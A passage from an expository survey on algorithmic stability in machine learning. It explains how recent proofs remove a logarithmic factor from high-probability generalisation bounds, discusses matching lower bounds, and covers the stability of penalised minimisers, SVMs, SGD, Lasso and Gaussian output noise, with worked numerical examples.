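These properties explain where the 2002 bound loses a factor of √n. Each gᵢ depends on n − 1 other examples, which together can make it fluctuate by order γ√n. McDiarmid's inequality does not rule out all the gᵢ fluctuating together, which would make their average fluctuate just as much. But the mean of gᵢgⱼ is at most 4γ² for i ≠ j, so most of the fluctuations cancel in the average, whose standard deviation is of order γ + L/√n. Feldman and Vondrák had used a similar argument in 2018 to bound the mean squared gap by 16γ² + 2/n for L = 1.

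High-probability bounds need higher moments, measured here by ‖X‖ₚ = (E|X|ᵖ)^(1/p). By Markov's inequality, |X| exceeds e‖X‖ₚ with probability at most e^(−p), so setting p = ln(1/δ) gives a bound that fails with probability at most δ. If ‖X‖ₚ grows like p, the bound therefore has a term in ln(1/δ), and if it grows like √p, the term is in √(ln(1/δ)).

Each gᵢ is the sum of its mean given zᵢ and a remainder hᵢ. The conditional means are independent and bounded, so standard inequalities bound their sum by the sampling term. Each remainder has mean zero given zᵢ alone and also given all the examples other than zᵢ. Bousquet and colleagues bounded the sum of the remainders by averaging over nested blocks of 1, 2, 4, … examples. Each block size adds a term of order pnγ to the bound, and there are about log₂ n block sizes, which produces the factor ln n.

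### How the 2026 proof removes the logarithm

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen avoid the levels by treating all examples at once. They first take every example to be a fair random sign εᵢ = ±1. The two mean-zero conditions then imply that hᵢ = εᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ depends only on the other signs and has mean zero. Let F be the sum of the hᵢ. It is enough to show that E exp(t|F|) is at most a fixed constant for some t of order 1/(nγ), since the moments of F then grow no faster than pnγ.

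For |x| ≤ 1/4, eˣ is at most √(1 + 2x)·exp(4x²). Applying this to each thᵢ and then using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E exp(tF) ≤ √(E Πᵢ(1 + 2thᵢ)) · √(E exp(8t² Σᵢ hᵢ²)).

The second factor, √(Σᵢ hᵢ²), is easier to bound. Its mean is at most nγ, and McDiarmid's inequality shows that it rarely goes far above that mean.

The first factor contains the new idea. Let aᵢ = 2tqᵢ, and let the Uᵢ be independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. Define a random map on the 2ⁿ sign vectors that sends x to the vector whose i-th sign is + if Uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and − otherwise. The map fixes x with probability Πᵢ(1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2. Summing over x shows that E Πᵢ(1 + 2thᵢ) is the expected number of fixed points.

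If every aᵢ were zero, the map would send all vectors to one random vector and have exactly one fixed point. In general the aᵢ are small and change little when one sign changes. Two vectors that differ in s signs can both be fixed points only if s of the numbers Uᵢ each fall in an interval of length at most of order s/n. Given one fixed point, the expected number of others is below 1.7 for every n. It follows that the expected number of fixed points is at most about 6.4, with no factor of ln n.

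To extend the result to arbitrary data, the proof pairs each example with an independent copy and lets a random sign choose between them. With the pairs fixed, only the signs vary, and the sign-vector result applies. One of the mean-zero conditions fails slightly after this step, and McDiarmid's inequality shows that the correction is also of order pnγ. For every p ≥ 2, the result is

‖R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))‖ₚ ≤ 33pγ + L√(2p/n).

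### What the bounds give for 10,000 examples

The table uses n = 10,000, γ = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.01. The third column shows only the stability term, with all constants set to 1. The last column gives the whole bound with the constants from the proofs. The sampling term is 0.021 when its constant is set to 1.

| Bound | Stability term | Value with constants of 1 | Whole bound with proved constants |
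|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√(n ln(1/δ)) | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(γL ln(1/δ)) | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ ln n ln(n/δ) | 1.3 | constant unspecified |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ ln n ln(1/δ) | 0.42 | 86 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026 | γ ln(1/δ) | 0.046 | 6.0 |

The third column does not fall steadily, because the logarithms in the two middle bounds outweigh their better dependence on γ at this sample size. The newest term is the smallest, but its proved constants undo the advantage. In full, the bound is

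e[33γ ln(e²/δ) + L√(2 ln(e²/δ)/n)],

where the outer factor e comes from Markov's inequality. The stability part alone is 5.9. Since the loss never exceeds 1, every value in the last column is vacuous.

At this n and δ, the 2002 bound is about 0.015 + 304γ and the newest is about 0.099 + 593γ, so the 2002 bound is smaller for every γ. The 2002 bound is informative up to γ ≈ 0.0032, and the newest only up to γ ≈ 0.0015. With more data, the newest bound's better rate can make it the smallest. For a million examples and γ = 0.001, the 2002 bound is 3.0, the 2018 bound is 0.93 and the newest is 0.60.

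For moderate confidence, a cruder method, Chebyshev's inequality, gives a better bound than any in the last column. In the example, the 2018 bound on the mean squared gap is 16γ² + 2/n = 0.0018. At δ = 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a single-sample bound of √(0.0018/0.01) ≈ 0.42, which is weak but informative. The bound grows quickly as δ falls, reaching 4.2 at δ = 0.0001.

### Lower bounds and the difficulty of a bounded loss

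Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, gave what they believed to be the first nontrivial lower bound for uniformly stable algorithms. In their construction, each example is a vector along one of 4n² perpendicular directions, in either orientation, and the learner has to predict the vector itself. For a direction it has seen, the learner moves its prediction a distance of order γ towards the orientation in the sample. This lowers the training error but leaves the expected error unchanged, because on new data the shift helps and hurts equally often. The vectors are longer in half the directions, so a sample with more short vectors than usual lowers the training error further. With probability at least 3/64, the gap between expected and training error is at least γ/4 + L/(32√n).

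This matches the upper bounds at a fixed confidence level but leaves the dependence on δ open. Bousquet and colleagues had already shown that a moment of order pnγ is unavoidable for sums of weakly interacting functions. Their example contains the square of a sum of n random signs. However, its individual functions reach values of order nγ, which is 100 in the numerical example, while the loss is bounded by 1. The example therefore did not settle whether a learner with a bounded loss could have such a large gap.

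A simple attempt shows the difficulty. Let each example be a fair sign X, let T be the sum of the n training signs, and let the learner's loss at X be L/2 − γTX. The term γTX averages to zero on new data but lowers the mean training loss by γT²/n, so the gap is γT²/n. With probability roughly e^(−p), |T| reaches order √(np) and the gap reaches the desired order γp. But the loss at a single point then moves by γ√(np), which may exceed the permitted range. Clipping this movement at L reduces the gap to L|T|/n, which is of order L√(p/n) and no larger than the sampling term. Dewasurendra observes that clipping starts at p ≈ L²/(γ²n), where γp begins to exceed L√(p/n). Clipping therefore removes the part of the gap that the construction was meant to produce. In the numerical example, clipping starts at p = 1, and at δ = 0.01 it reduces the gap from about 0.046 to about 0.021, ignoring constants.

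### Rare features and ramps

The gap in the simple attempt is the amount by which the learner shifts its loss according to a feature, multiplied by the feature's imbalance in the training data. The shift is γ√(np) and the imbalance is √(p/n). Dewasurendra obtains a product of the same order from a much smaller shift, of order γp, and an imbalance of at least 1/4. A shift of order γp stays within the loss range as long as γp is below L, so clipping is unnecessary.

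An imbalance of 1/4 means that at least 62.5% of the training examples have the value +1 on a feature that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in the population. For any one feature, the probability of this is at most e^(−n/32). Dewasurendra therefore gives each example a very large number of independent sign features, enough that exactly one crosses the threshold with probability at least 6e^(−p/2).

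A ramp controls how strongly the learner uses each feature. The learner ignores a feature until the sum of its training values comes within p/8 of the threshold. The ramp then rises with slope γ/2 to a cap of γp/16. Replacing one example changes each sum by at most 2 and each ramp's value by at most γ. The loss depends on the ramps through a difference of two maxima, which changes by at most twice the largest change in any ramp, regardless of the number of features. A scaling factor keeps the total change in loss below γ.

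Flipping the sign of every feature flips the sign of this difference of maxima, so its mean on new data is zero. On the training data, the feature that crossed the threshold dominates and lowers the mean loss by a constant multiple of γp.

One ramp width would match the upper bound at only one confidence level. Dewasurendra includes ramps for p = 16, 64, 256 and so on in the same problem. When a feature in one group crosses its threshold, ramps from smaller groups have at most a quarter of its height, and those from larger groups are almost certainly inactive. A small memory of the training examples supplies the gap at ordinary confidence levels, and a separate random sign supplies the sampling term. For all sufficiently large n, the resulting learner satisfies

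P(gap ≥ c·min{L, γp + L√(p/n)}) ≥ e^(−p)

for every p from 1 up to a constant multiple of n, where c is a universal constant. One learner thus attains the whole curve of the upper bound, up to constants.

The learner is highly artificial. For n = 10,000 it needs more than 10⁶⁸ features. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026) gives its own construction, which covers every n and every p ≥ 1, with c = 1/256, and needs at most 2ⁿ different examples.

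### What the match implies

Many analyses of training procedures first prove a value of γ and then insert it into a general theorem. The constructions show that if such a theorem uses only γ, L, n and δ, its stability term must be at least of order γ ln(1/δ). According to Dewasurendra, a theorem could give a better bound by also using curvature of the loss, data-dependent stability, randomness in the algorithm or restrictions on how the model represents its inputs.

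The match does not determine the constants, and a bound's usefulness depends on them. In the numerical example, a fixed model whose loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a gap of at least 0.012 on about 1% of samples. The largest gap possible under uniform stability at δ = 0.01 is therefore between 0.012 and the 0.42 given by Chebyshev's inequality. Better constants could lower the upper figure considerably.

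The variance of the loss is one kind of extra information. The November bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen is

84γ ln(e²/δ) + 2√(V ln(e²/δ)/n) + 4L ln(e²/δ)/n,

where V is the variance of the learned model's loss on new data. Since V is at most L·R(A(S)), an accurate model has a small sampling term. For a given δ, the bound therefore shrinks like 1/n whenever γ and the expected error do.

### Faster rates for the excess risk

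The excess risk is R(A(S)) − R*, where R* is the lowest expected error of any model in the family. It can shrink faster than the sampling term suggests, because the learned model and the best model face the same examples. If a sample happens to be hard for both, the difference between their losses may hardly change. A Bernstein condition makes this precise by requiring that, for every model w, some best model u satisfies

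Var(ℓ(w, Z) − ℓ(u, Z)) ≤ B(R(w) − R*).

As a model's expected error approaches the optimum, the difference in losses must then become less variable.

Predicting a number Z in [0, 1] with squared error satisfies the condition. If Z has mean μ and variance v, the best prediction is μ, and the excess risk of predicting w is (w − μ)². The difference in loss between w and μ is (w − μ)(w + μ − 2Z), which has variance 4v(w − μ)². The condition therefore holds with B = 4v, which is at most 1.

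According to Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy combined uniform stability with a condition of this type in 2021. For an algorithm that minimises the training error exactly, their bound on the excess risk is of order (γ ln n + (L + B)/n) ln(1/δ). The November paper removes the ln n. With γ of order 1/n, the bound is then of order ln(1/δ)/n instead of 1/√n.

The constants are again large. When the algorithm outputs the mean of 10,000 numbers, γ ≤ 0.0002, and the explicit bound at δ = 0.01 is about 0.11. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the mean limits the excess risk to about 0.00026, roughly 400 times less.

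Strongly convex losses curve upwards at least as fast as (λ/2)‖w‖² in every direction. If such a loss is also G-Lipschitz, the minimiser of the training error has a mean excess risk of order G²/(λn). Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but is larger by a factor of 1/δ. In 2009 Shalev-Shwartz and co-workers reduced this factor to ln(1/δ), but they had to assume that the expected error is smooth, and their bound had a worse dependence on λ. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove a bound of order G² ln(1/δ)/(λn) that doesn't require smoothness or depend on the number of parameters.

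### Vectors, gradients and unequal sensitivities

The November results come from a more general theorem for Hilbert spaces, which are vector spaces with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions. Each term hᵢ may now be a vector, and replacing example j may move it by an amount γᵢⱼ that depends on both i and j. If the terms satisfy the two mean-zero conditions, the p-th moment of the length of their sum is at most 15p times the square root of the sum of all γᵢⱼ². The proof reconstructs the sum from the effects of replacing pairs of examples, without using random signs. It bounds all pairs together, which again avoids adding up log n levels.

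Giving each example its own sensitivity tightens the bound when a few examples matter much more than the rest. If replacing example j changes the loss by at most γⱼ, the bound uses the root mean square of the γⱼ instead of the largest. The earlier algorithm reads only the first 100 of 10,000 examples, and each of those 100 can change the loss by 1. Its uniform stability is therefore 1, but the root mean square is 0.1.

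The extension to vectors matters for gradients because, in non-convex problems, an optimiser may reach a point where the gradient of the training error is small without reaching a minimum. The theorem bounds the distance between that gradient and the gradient of the expected error, with constants that do not depend on the number of parameters. Using it requires knowing how much the gradient of the loss at the learned parameters, rather than the loss itself, changes between neighbouring samples.

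A small gradient implies a small excess risk if R(w) − R* is at most a constant times ‖∇R(w)‖². Under this condition, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen obtain an excess risk of order 1/n² at fixed confidence. They require gradient stability of order 1/n, a training gradient of length at most order 1/n, and a gradient variance of order 1/n at the best model. The last requirement excludes most noisy problems. In the example of predicting a number by the sample mean, the mean excess risk is exactly v/n, so it can be of order 1/n² only if the variance v falls as 1/n.

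## Which learning procedures are stable and which are not

Mathematicians have proved values of γ or c_A for several common procedures and have shown that others are unstable.

### Minimising the training error with a penalty

Let A(S) be the minimiser of F_S(w) = R_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², the training error plus a penalty on large parameters. Suppose the loss is convex and G-Lipschitz in w. The penalty makes F_S strongly convex, so for every w

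F_S(w) ≥ F_S(A(S)) + (λ/2)‖w − A(S)‖².

Take a neighbouring sample S′ and write a = A(S) and a′ = A(S′). Applying the inequality to F_S at a′ and to F_S′ at a, then adding the results, gives

λ‖a − a′‖² ≤ [F_S(a′) − F_S′(a′)] − [F_S(a) − F_S′(a)].

Inside each bracket the penalty and the n − 1 shared losses cancel. Only the losses on zᵢ and zᵢ′ remain, each divided by n. Between a and a′ each of them changes by at most G‖a − a′‖, so the right-hand side is at most (2G/n)‖a − a′‖. It follows that

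c_A ≤ 2G/(λn) and γ ≤ G c_A ≤ 2G²/(λn).

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved the result for the loss, and *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity* (Liu, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) restated it for the parameters. The constant in the bound is the best possible, as the following case shows. If each example is z = ±1 and the loss is −Gzw plus a constant, the minimiser is G/λ times the mean of the examples, and flipping one example moves it by exactly 2G/(λn).

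Other penalties also give stability if they curve enough. Liu and colleagues consider penalties N that satisfy N(a) + N(a′) − 2N((a + a′)/2) ≥ c‖a − a′‖^ξ for some constants c > 0 and ξ > 1. The parameter sensitivity is then of order (1/(λn))^(1/(ξ−1)). This is 1/(λn) for the squared length (ξ = 2) and (1/(λn))^(1/3) for ξ = 4, which shrinks more slowly as λn grows. The sum of absolute values |w₁| + … + |w_d| fails the condition because it is linear between any two vectors whose coordinates have the same signs.

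### The support vector machine and the price of stability

The support vector machine minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, φ(x)⟩) with the penalty above, where y = ±1 is the label and φ(x) is a vector of features. A kernel function k supplies the inner products of these feature vectors. If no feature vector is longer than B, the hinge loss is B-Lipschitz in w and

c_A ≤ 2B/(λn).

For λ = 0.1, B = 1 and n = 10,000 this is 0.002. Rivasplata and colleagues give the same formula for a kernel bounded by B. In the derivation above, B must bound the feature length √k(x, x) rather than k itself, but the two conditions agree when B = 1, as with the Gaussian kernel.

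Software often minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the hinge losses. Rivasplata and colleagues note that this is the same problem with C = 1/(λn). In these terms c_A ≤ 2BC, so the sensitivity bound shrinks only if C does. A user who keeps C = 1 while collecting more data therefore gets c_A ≤ 2B at every sample size.

Knowing c_A can be worth much more than knowing γ. With the hinge loss clipped at 1, the example has γ ≤ 0.002, and Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 bound on the gap at δ = 0.01 is 0.62. Liu and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned vector lies within c_A√(2n ln(2/δ)) of its mean. They then apply uniform convergence to that ball alone. For linear predictors and a loss that is 1-Lipschitz in the score, the gap is at most

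2B c_A √(2 ln(2/δ)) + L√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. At the same total failure probability of 0.01, this comes to 0.030. The worst-case constructions for uniform stability do not rule out such a bound, because it also uses the linearity of the predictor.

More regularisation lowers c_A but worsens the fit. The support vector machine's weight vector is never longer than B/λ. With B = 1 and λ = 10, c_A is at most 0.00002, but every score lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the hinge loss is at least 0.9 on every example. The predicted labels may still be correct, since they depend only on the sign of the score.

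To put constants on the earlier balance at λ of order 1/√n, compare A(S) with a fixed model w* of length D. The objective at A(S) is no higher than at w*, so the mean training error of A(S) is at most R(w*) + (λ/2)D². Adding the bound on the mean gap gives

E R(A(S)) ≤ R(w*) + (λ/2)D² + 2G²/(λn).

The sum of the two extra terms is smallest at λ = 2G/(D√n), where the terms are equal and add up to 2GD/√n. For G = D = 1 and n = 10,000, this gives λ = 0.02, γ ≤ 0.01 and an excess error of at most 0.02. If only a model with D = 10 fits the data well, the best λ is 0.002 and the bound on the excess error rises to 0.2.

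These results apply only to the exact minimiser, a limitation that *Patterns, predictions, and actions* also mentions. A solver that stops when the objective is within ε of its minimum can be as far as √(2ε/λ) from the minimiser, which adds up to 2√(2ε/λ) to c_A. In the example with c_A ≤ 0.002, this addition equals the original bound when ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

### Stochastic gradient descent on smooth convex losses

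Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, analysed the optimiser's steps instead of the minimum it is heading for. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a training example i_t at each step t and moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, z_{i_t}),

where η_t is the step size. Run SGD on two neighbouring samples from the same starting point and with the same sequence of indices. The question is how far apart the two runs drift.

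Suppose first that step t uses an example the samples share. Both runs then apply the same map to different points u and v. Let g be the difference between the gradients at u and v. The squared distance after the step is

‖u − v‖² − 2η_t⟨g, u − v⟩ + η_t²‖g‖².

A loss is M-smooth if its gradient changes by at most M‖u − v‖ between any two points u and v. If the loss is also convex, then ⟨g, u − v⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/M, where g is the gradient at u minus the gradient at v. A gradient step of size η_t ≤ 2/M from each point therefore cannot increase the distance between them, and the update is called non-expansive.

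With probability 1/n the step uses the example in which the samples differ. Each run then moves by at most η_tG, so the distance grows by at most 2η_tG. The mean distance thus increases by at most 2Gη_t/n per step, and after T steps

E‖w_T − w_T′‖ ≤ (2G/n) Σ η_t and γ ≤ (2G²/n) Σ η_t.

The sum of the step sizes appears in this bound where 1/λ appears in the bound for the penalised minimiser, so stopping early acts like a penalty. For K passes over the data with a constant step size η, the bound is γ ≤ 2G²Kη. This does not depend on the sample size n, so more data improves the bound only if η shrinks as n grows.

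The expectation is over the random indices. If SGD draws them independently, it may use the replaced example many times under an unlucky seed. If it instead goes through the data in a fixed order, it uses each example once per pass, and the distance is at most 2GKη for every order. The parameter sensitivity c_A is then itself at most 2GKη, so this version can be used in theorems that assume c_A is small.

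The linear loss −Gzw attains the bound exactly, since each step on the replaced example moves the runs 2η_tG further apart and no step brings them closer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, prove a lower bound that matches up to constants, using quadratic losses modified to be Lipschitz. They add that practitioners do not usually see generalisation worsen steadily as training continues. For linear models, they obtain stability that does not worsen with T even when the penalty is as small as order 1/n⁴, but only on average and under a condition on the data.

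If the loss is strongly convex, the bound no longer depends on the number of steps T. With a constant step size η ≤ 1/M and a projection that keeps the parameters in a bounded set, each shared step shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ηλ. The contributions then form a geometric series, and Hardt and colleagues get γ ≤ 2G²/(λn) for any number of steps. The exact minimiser has the same bound, except that here G must bound the gradient of the penalised loss.

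Low error also requires a good fit. The average of the parameter vectors from all T steps has about half the instability of the last one. If training starts within distance D of a minimiser, a classical bound on the optimisation error gives a total excess of at most about

D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + G²ηT/n.

For n = 10,000 and D = G = 1, one pass with η = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.02. Ten passes with η = 0.001 give 0.0155, so repeated passes need not weaken the bound if the steps are smaller.

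### Non-convex and non-smooth losses

Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by 1 + η_tM. Hardt and colleagues control this growth by using step sizes of at most c/t and by exploiting a delay. The probability that SGD meets the replaced example in its first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and until then the runs are identical. By the time they separate, the steps are already small, and from t₀ to T the distance grows by a factor of at most about (T/t₀)^(cM). With the best t₀ and a loss in [0, 1], the result is

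γ ≤ (1 + 1/(cM))/(n − 1) · (2cG²)^(1/(cM+1)) · T^(cM/(cM+1)).

The bound depends strongly on the product cM. For n = 10,000, ten passes and c = G = 1, it is 0.089 when M = 1 but 4.1 when M = 10, which is vacuous. The schedule is also restrictive, because the step sizes in passes two to ten add up to only about 2.3c. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, improves the bound by replacing M with M minus the decay rate. Gradient clipping and dropout reduce the effective G.

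Zhang and colleagues sharpened the rate from T^(a/(1+a))/n to T^a/n^(1+a), where a = cM, and constructed losses that attain the new rate. Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 0.032 to 0.001 for a = 1, n = 10,000 and ten passes over the data. But practitioners often keep the step size constant, and Zhang and colleagues show that the distance between the two runs can then grow exponentially with T. For example, while both runs are in a region where the loss curves downwards like −w²/2, a step size of 0.01 multiplies the distance by 1.01 at each step, or about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps.

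Convexity without smoothness does not guarantee non-expansive updates either. Take the loss |w| and two runs at 0.001 and −0.001. A step of size 0.1 moves them to −0.099 and 0.099, so their distance grows from 0.002 to 0.198 although both used the same example. Bassily and colleagues bound this growth using the fact that ⟨g, u − v⟩ is never negative for a convex loss, where u and v are the two runs' parameters and g is the difference between their subgradients. The squared distance then grows by at most 4η²G² per shared step, where η is the step size and G bounds the subgradient norms. Over T steps, this adds a term of order ηG√T to the distance. They also show that this term is unavoidable in high dimensions.

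The table compares the bounds for n = 10,000 and ten passes, so T = 100,000, with G = M = 1. The non-smooth row assumes parameters in the unit ball and a fixed order of examples.

| Loss | Step size | Bound on γ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, smooth, λ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 2/(λn) | 0.002 |
| Convex, smooth | 0.01 | 2ηT/n | 0.2 |
| Convex, non-smooth | 0.01 | 2η√T + 4ηT/n | 6.7 (vacuous) |
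| Non-convex, smooth | 1/t | as above, with cM = 1 | 0.089 |
| Non-convex, smooth | 0.01 | exponential in ηT | vacuous |

Stability guarantees for the support vector machine depend on how it is trained. The exact minimiser of the regularised hinge loss is stable, because the proof requires only a convex Lipschitz loss and a penalty. The analysis of SGD for smooth losses does not apply, because the hinge loss has a kink.

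In the non-smooth case, the standard step size of 1/√n makes the stability bound vacuous even after one pass over the data. Bassily and colleagues recover nearly the best balance between stability and optimisation error by taking about n² much smaller steps. For n = 10,000, that means 10⁸ steps of size 10⁻⁶, or 10,000 passes.

The instability can cause real overfitting. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) proves that, from the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess error is of order 1/(ηT) + η√T. With η of order 1/√n, one pass achieves the best possible rate, but a second pass can raise the excess error to a constant that does not shrink with n. The same paper proves a lower bound of order η√n on the generalisation gap after one pass. At this step size, the gap can therefore be constant even though the expected error is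 nearly optimal, so SGD can also learn without being stable.

### Extensions of the SGD analysis

Squared error on an unbounded domain is not Lipschitz, so none of the results above cover it directly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) replaced the worst-case distance with ε², the mean squared distance between parameters when a fresh example replaces a training example. For a nonnegative M-smooth loss, the squared length of the gradient is at most 2M times the loss, so the steps are short wherever the loss is small. Choosing the free constant in the resulting inequality optimally gives

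mean gap ≤ ε√(2Mr) + Mε²/2,

where r is the mean training error. For M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.01 when r = 0.5 but only 0.00005 when r = 0. It limits the mean gap, however, and does not provide a bound in ln(1/δ).

Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, extend this approach to momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. Hardt and colleagues had conjectured that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalisation. For smooth convex losses and a constant momentum parameter b below 1, Lei and colleagues find that momentum worsens the stability bound by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − b)^(3/2), about 32 for b = 0.9. With suitable step sizes, the excess error still has the optimal rate 1/√n. However, they cite Attia and Koren's result that uniform stability, a worst-case measure, can deteriorate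 exponentially with the number of steps for Nesterov's accelerated method run on full gradients.

Computer arithmetic also affects the proof. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) studies SGD that rounds its parameters to a grid of spacing Δ. For one parameter and a smooth, convex, Lipschitz loss, γ is at most (2ηG + Δ)GT/n. With one parameter, two grid points at distance Δ remain within Δ of each other after a non-expansive step and rounding, but in two dimensions rounding can increase that distance to √2·Δ. With η = 0.001, G = 1 and Δ = 1/256, rounding nearly triples the bound. When the theorem's conditions do not hold, instability can grow as T² within the first pass.

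For neural networks, *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) proves uniform stability for a method that rescales each gradient by an estimate of the curvature. The proof requires smooth activation functions, a very wide network, parameters that stay near their starting values, suitable damping and step sizes, and a kernel matrix that is not close to singular. Under these conditions the network is almost linear in its parameters, so much of the reasoning for convex problems still applies. The bounds improve with width, but the theorem does not cover networks whose parameters move far during training.

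Choosing a model from any step of training requires a bound that holds for all steps at once. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that the instabilities of the individual steps add up to a stability coefficient for the whole path. The result covers non-convex losses with step sizes of at most c/t, if c is below 1/M and a projection keeps the parameters in a ball. For smooth convex losses the coefficient is of order T²/n, which exceeds 1 long before the end of the first pass unless the steps are tiny. When the order of examples is fixed and the candidates are the T parameter vectors of one run, one can instead apply a high-probability bound to each vector with δ/T in place of δ, which adds only a ln T term.

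### Near ties and sparse selection

Minimising the 0-1 loss can be unstable even with only two models. Suppose one model always predicts "yes", the other always predicts "no", and the algorithm returns the one with fewer training errors. If 5,001 of 10,001 labels are "yes", changing one of these to "no" makes the algorithm return the other model, which changes the loss at every test point by 1. The same can happen for every odd n, so γ = 1 for all such n. If the parameters of the two models are far apart, c_A is also large.

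The gap is nevertheless small. Hoeffding's inequality for two models limits it to 0.016 at δ = 0.01. When the labels are coin flips, the mean gap is 0.004, and a sample has exactly 5,001 "yes" labels with probability 0.8%. Counting the models gives a good bound directly, whereas uniform stability depends only on whether a tie can happen, not on how likely it is.

Methods that select a few features have a similar problem. The Lasso minimises squared error plus λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that sparsity and stability are incompatible in general, and the Lasso is their main example.

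An example with two features shows why. Let n − 1 training examples have features (1, 1) and label 1, so that the features are interchangeable. The last example also has label 1, but its features are (1, 0) in S and (0, 1) in S′. With λ = 0.1, the Lasso returns the weights (0.95, 0) on S and (0, 0.95) on S′. At a test point with features (1, 0) and label 1, the prediction falls from 0.95 to 0 and the squared error rises from 0.0025 to 1. These values do not depend on n. Using the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² instead divides the weight almost equally between the two features. For n = 10,000, both weights are about 0.49, and replacing the last example moves the weight vector by only about 0.0015, but neither weight is zero, so the solution is not sparse.

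The Lasso can still be a good method despite this instability. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) shows that the Lasso is equivalent to regression that guards against bounded errors in the features. The paper uses this equivalence to prove that, for bounded data and a penalty that shrinks slowly enough, the Lasso's error converges to that of the best linear predictor.

### Fitting random labels

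Some models can fit any labels at all, and for them uniform stability fails in a way that no refinement of the proofs can repair. The nearest-neighbour rule had a gap of 1/2 on coin-flip labels with distinct inputs. The same holds for every algorithm that reaches zero training error on all samples with distinct inputs, whatever the labels, because a new coin-flip label is independent of everything the algorithm has used. By the exchange argument the mean gap is at most γ, and therefore

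γ ≥ 1/2.

Uniform stability does not depend on the distribution, so the same γ applies whether the algorithm learns from random labels or real ones. For a deterministic classifier under the 0-1 loss, this γ must be 1. A larger substitute loss does not help if the algorithm also brings it to zero on the training data, because the average loss on new examples with random labels is still at least 1/2. With ten equally likely classes, this lower bound rises to 0.9.

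The argument also gives a practical test. If an algorithm's mean training error on random binary labels is r, its γ is at least 1/2 − r. So an algorithm with γ ≤ 0.02 must have a mean training error of at least 0.48 on such labels.

Hardt and colleagues write that SGD is guaranteed to generalise if it fits the data in a reasonable number of steps. That number has to be fixed in advance because of the random-label argument. Training for T steps and training until the error reaches zero are different algorithms, even if they return the same model on a particular sample. Training to zero error continues on random labels until it fits them. If it always reaches zero error, its γ is at least 1/2, however quickly it finishes on real data.

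Average forms of stability avoid this conclusion because they depend on the distribution, so they can be small for real labels and large for random ones. Adding noise to the output does not avoid it, because if the noise brings γ below 1/2, the noisy model's mean training error on random labels must be at least 1/2 − γ.

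## How Gaussian noise on the output creates stability, and what it costs

### The overlap of two noisy outputs

For neighbouring samples S and S′, adding Gaussian noise to the output gives two normal distributions of the same shape, whose centres A(S) and A(S′) are at most c_A apart. The total variation distance between these distributions measures how much they fail to overlap, and this limits how much the mean loss can change.

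Let D be the distance between the centres. The event on which the two probabilities differ most is the set of points closer to A(S) than to A(S′), where the first density is the higher one. Its boundary is flat and lies D/2 from each centre, so only the noise along the line between the centres matters. The event has probability Φ(D/(2σ)) under the first distribution and Φ(−D/(2σ)) under the second, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The difference is 2Φ(D/(2σ)) − 1. It grows with D, so the worst case is D = c_A:

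TV(Q_S, Q_S′) ≤ 2Φ(c_A/(2σ)) − 1 ≤ c_A/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40 c_A/σ.

The second inequality holds because the normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π). *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) proved a more general form of the exact value for a different purpose. The earlier bound from Pinsker's inequality, c_A/(2σ), is about a quarter larger.

For every loss in [0, L], including the 0-1 loss, the randomised algorithm is therefore uniformly stable in mean loss, with

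γ ≤ L[2Φ(c_A/(2σ)) − 1].

By the exchange argument, the mean gap over samples and noise is at most γ. The high-probability theorems give averaged bounds. Maurer proves single-draw bounds for the same randomisation, and these bounds belong with the PAC-Bayes methods in the next section.

### Small moves across a sharp boundary

Noise works well when replacing one training example moves the parameters only a little but can make the loss jump. For example, the earlier classifier labels a number "high" if it exceeds the mean of the training numbers. With n = 1,000, c_A = 0.001. If a replacement moves the cut-off from 0.500 to 0.501, a test point at 0.5005 changes its label, so γ = 1.

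We now add noise with σ = 0.05 to the cut-off. The test point gets the label "high" if the noisy cut-off falls below 0.5005. This happens with probability Φ(0.01) = 0.504 before the replacement and Φ(−0.01) = 0.496 after it, so the mean loss changes by 0.008. The general formula gives the same value, so the bound is exact here. At a test point of 0.6, the change is only 0.001.

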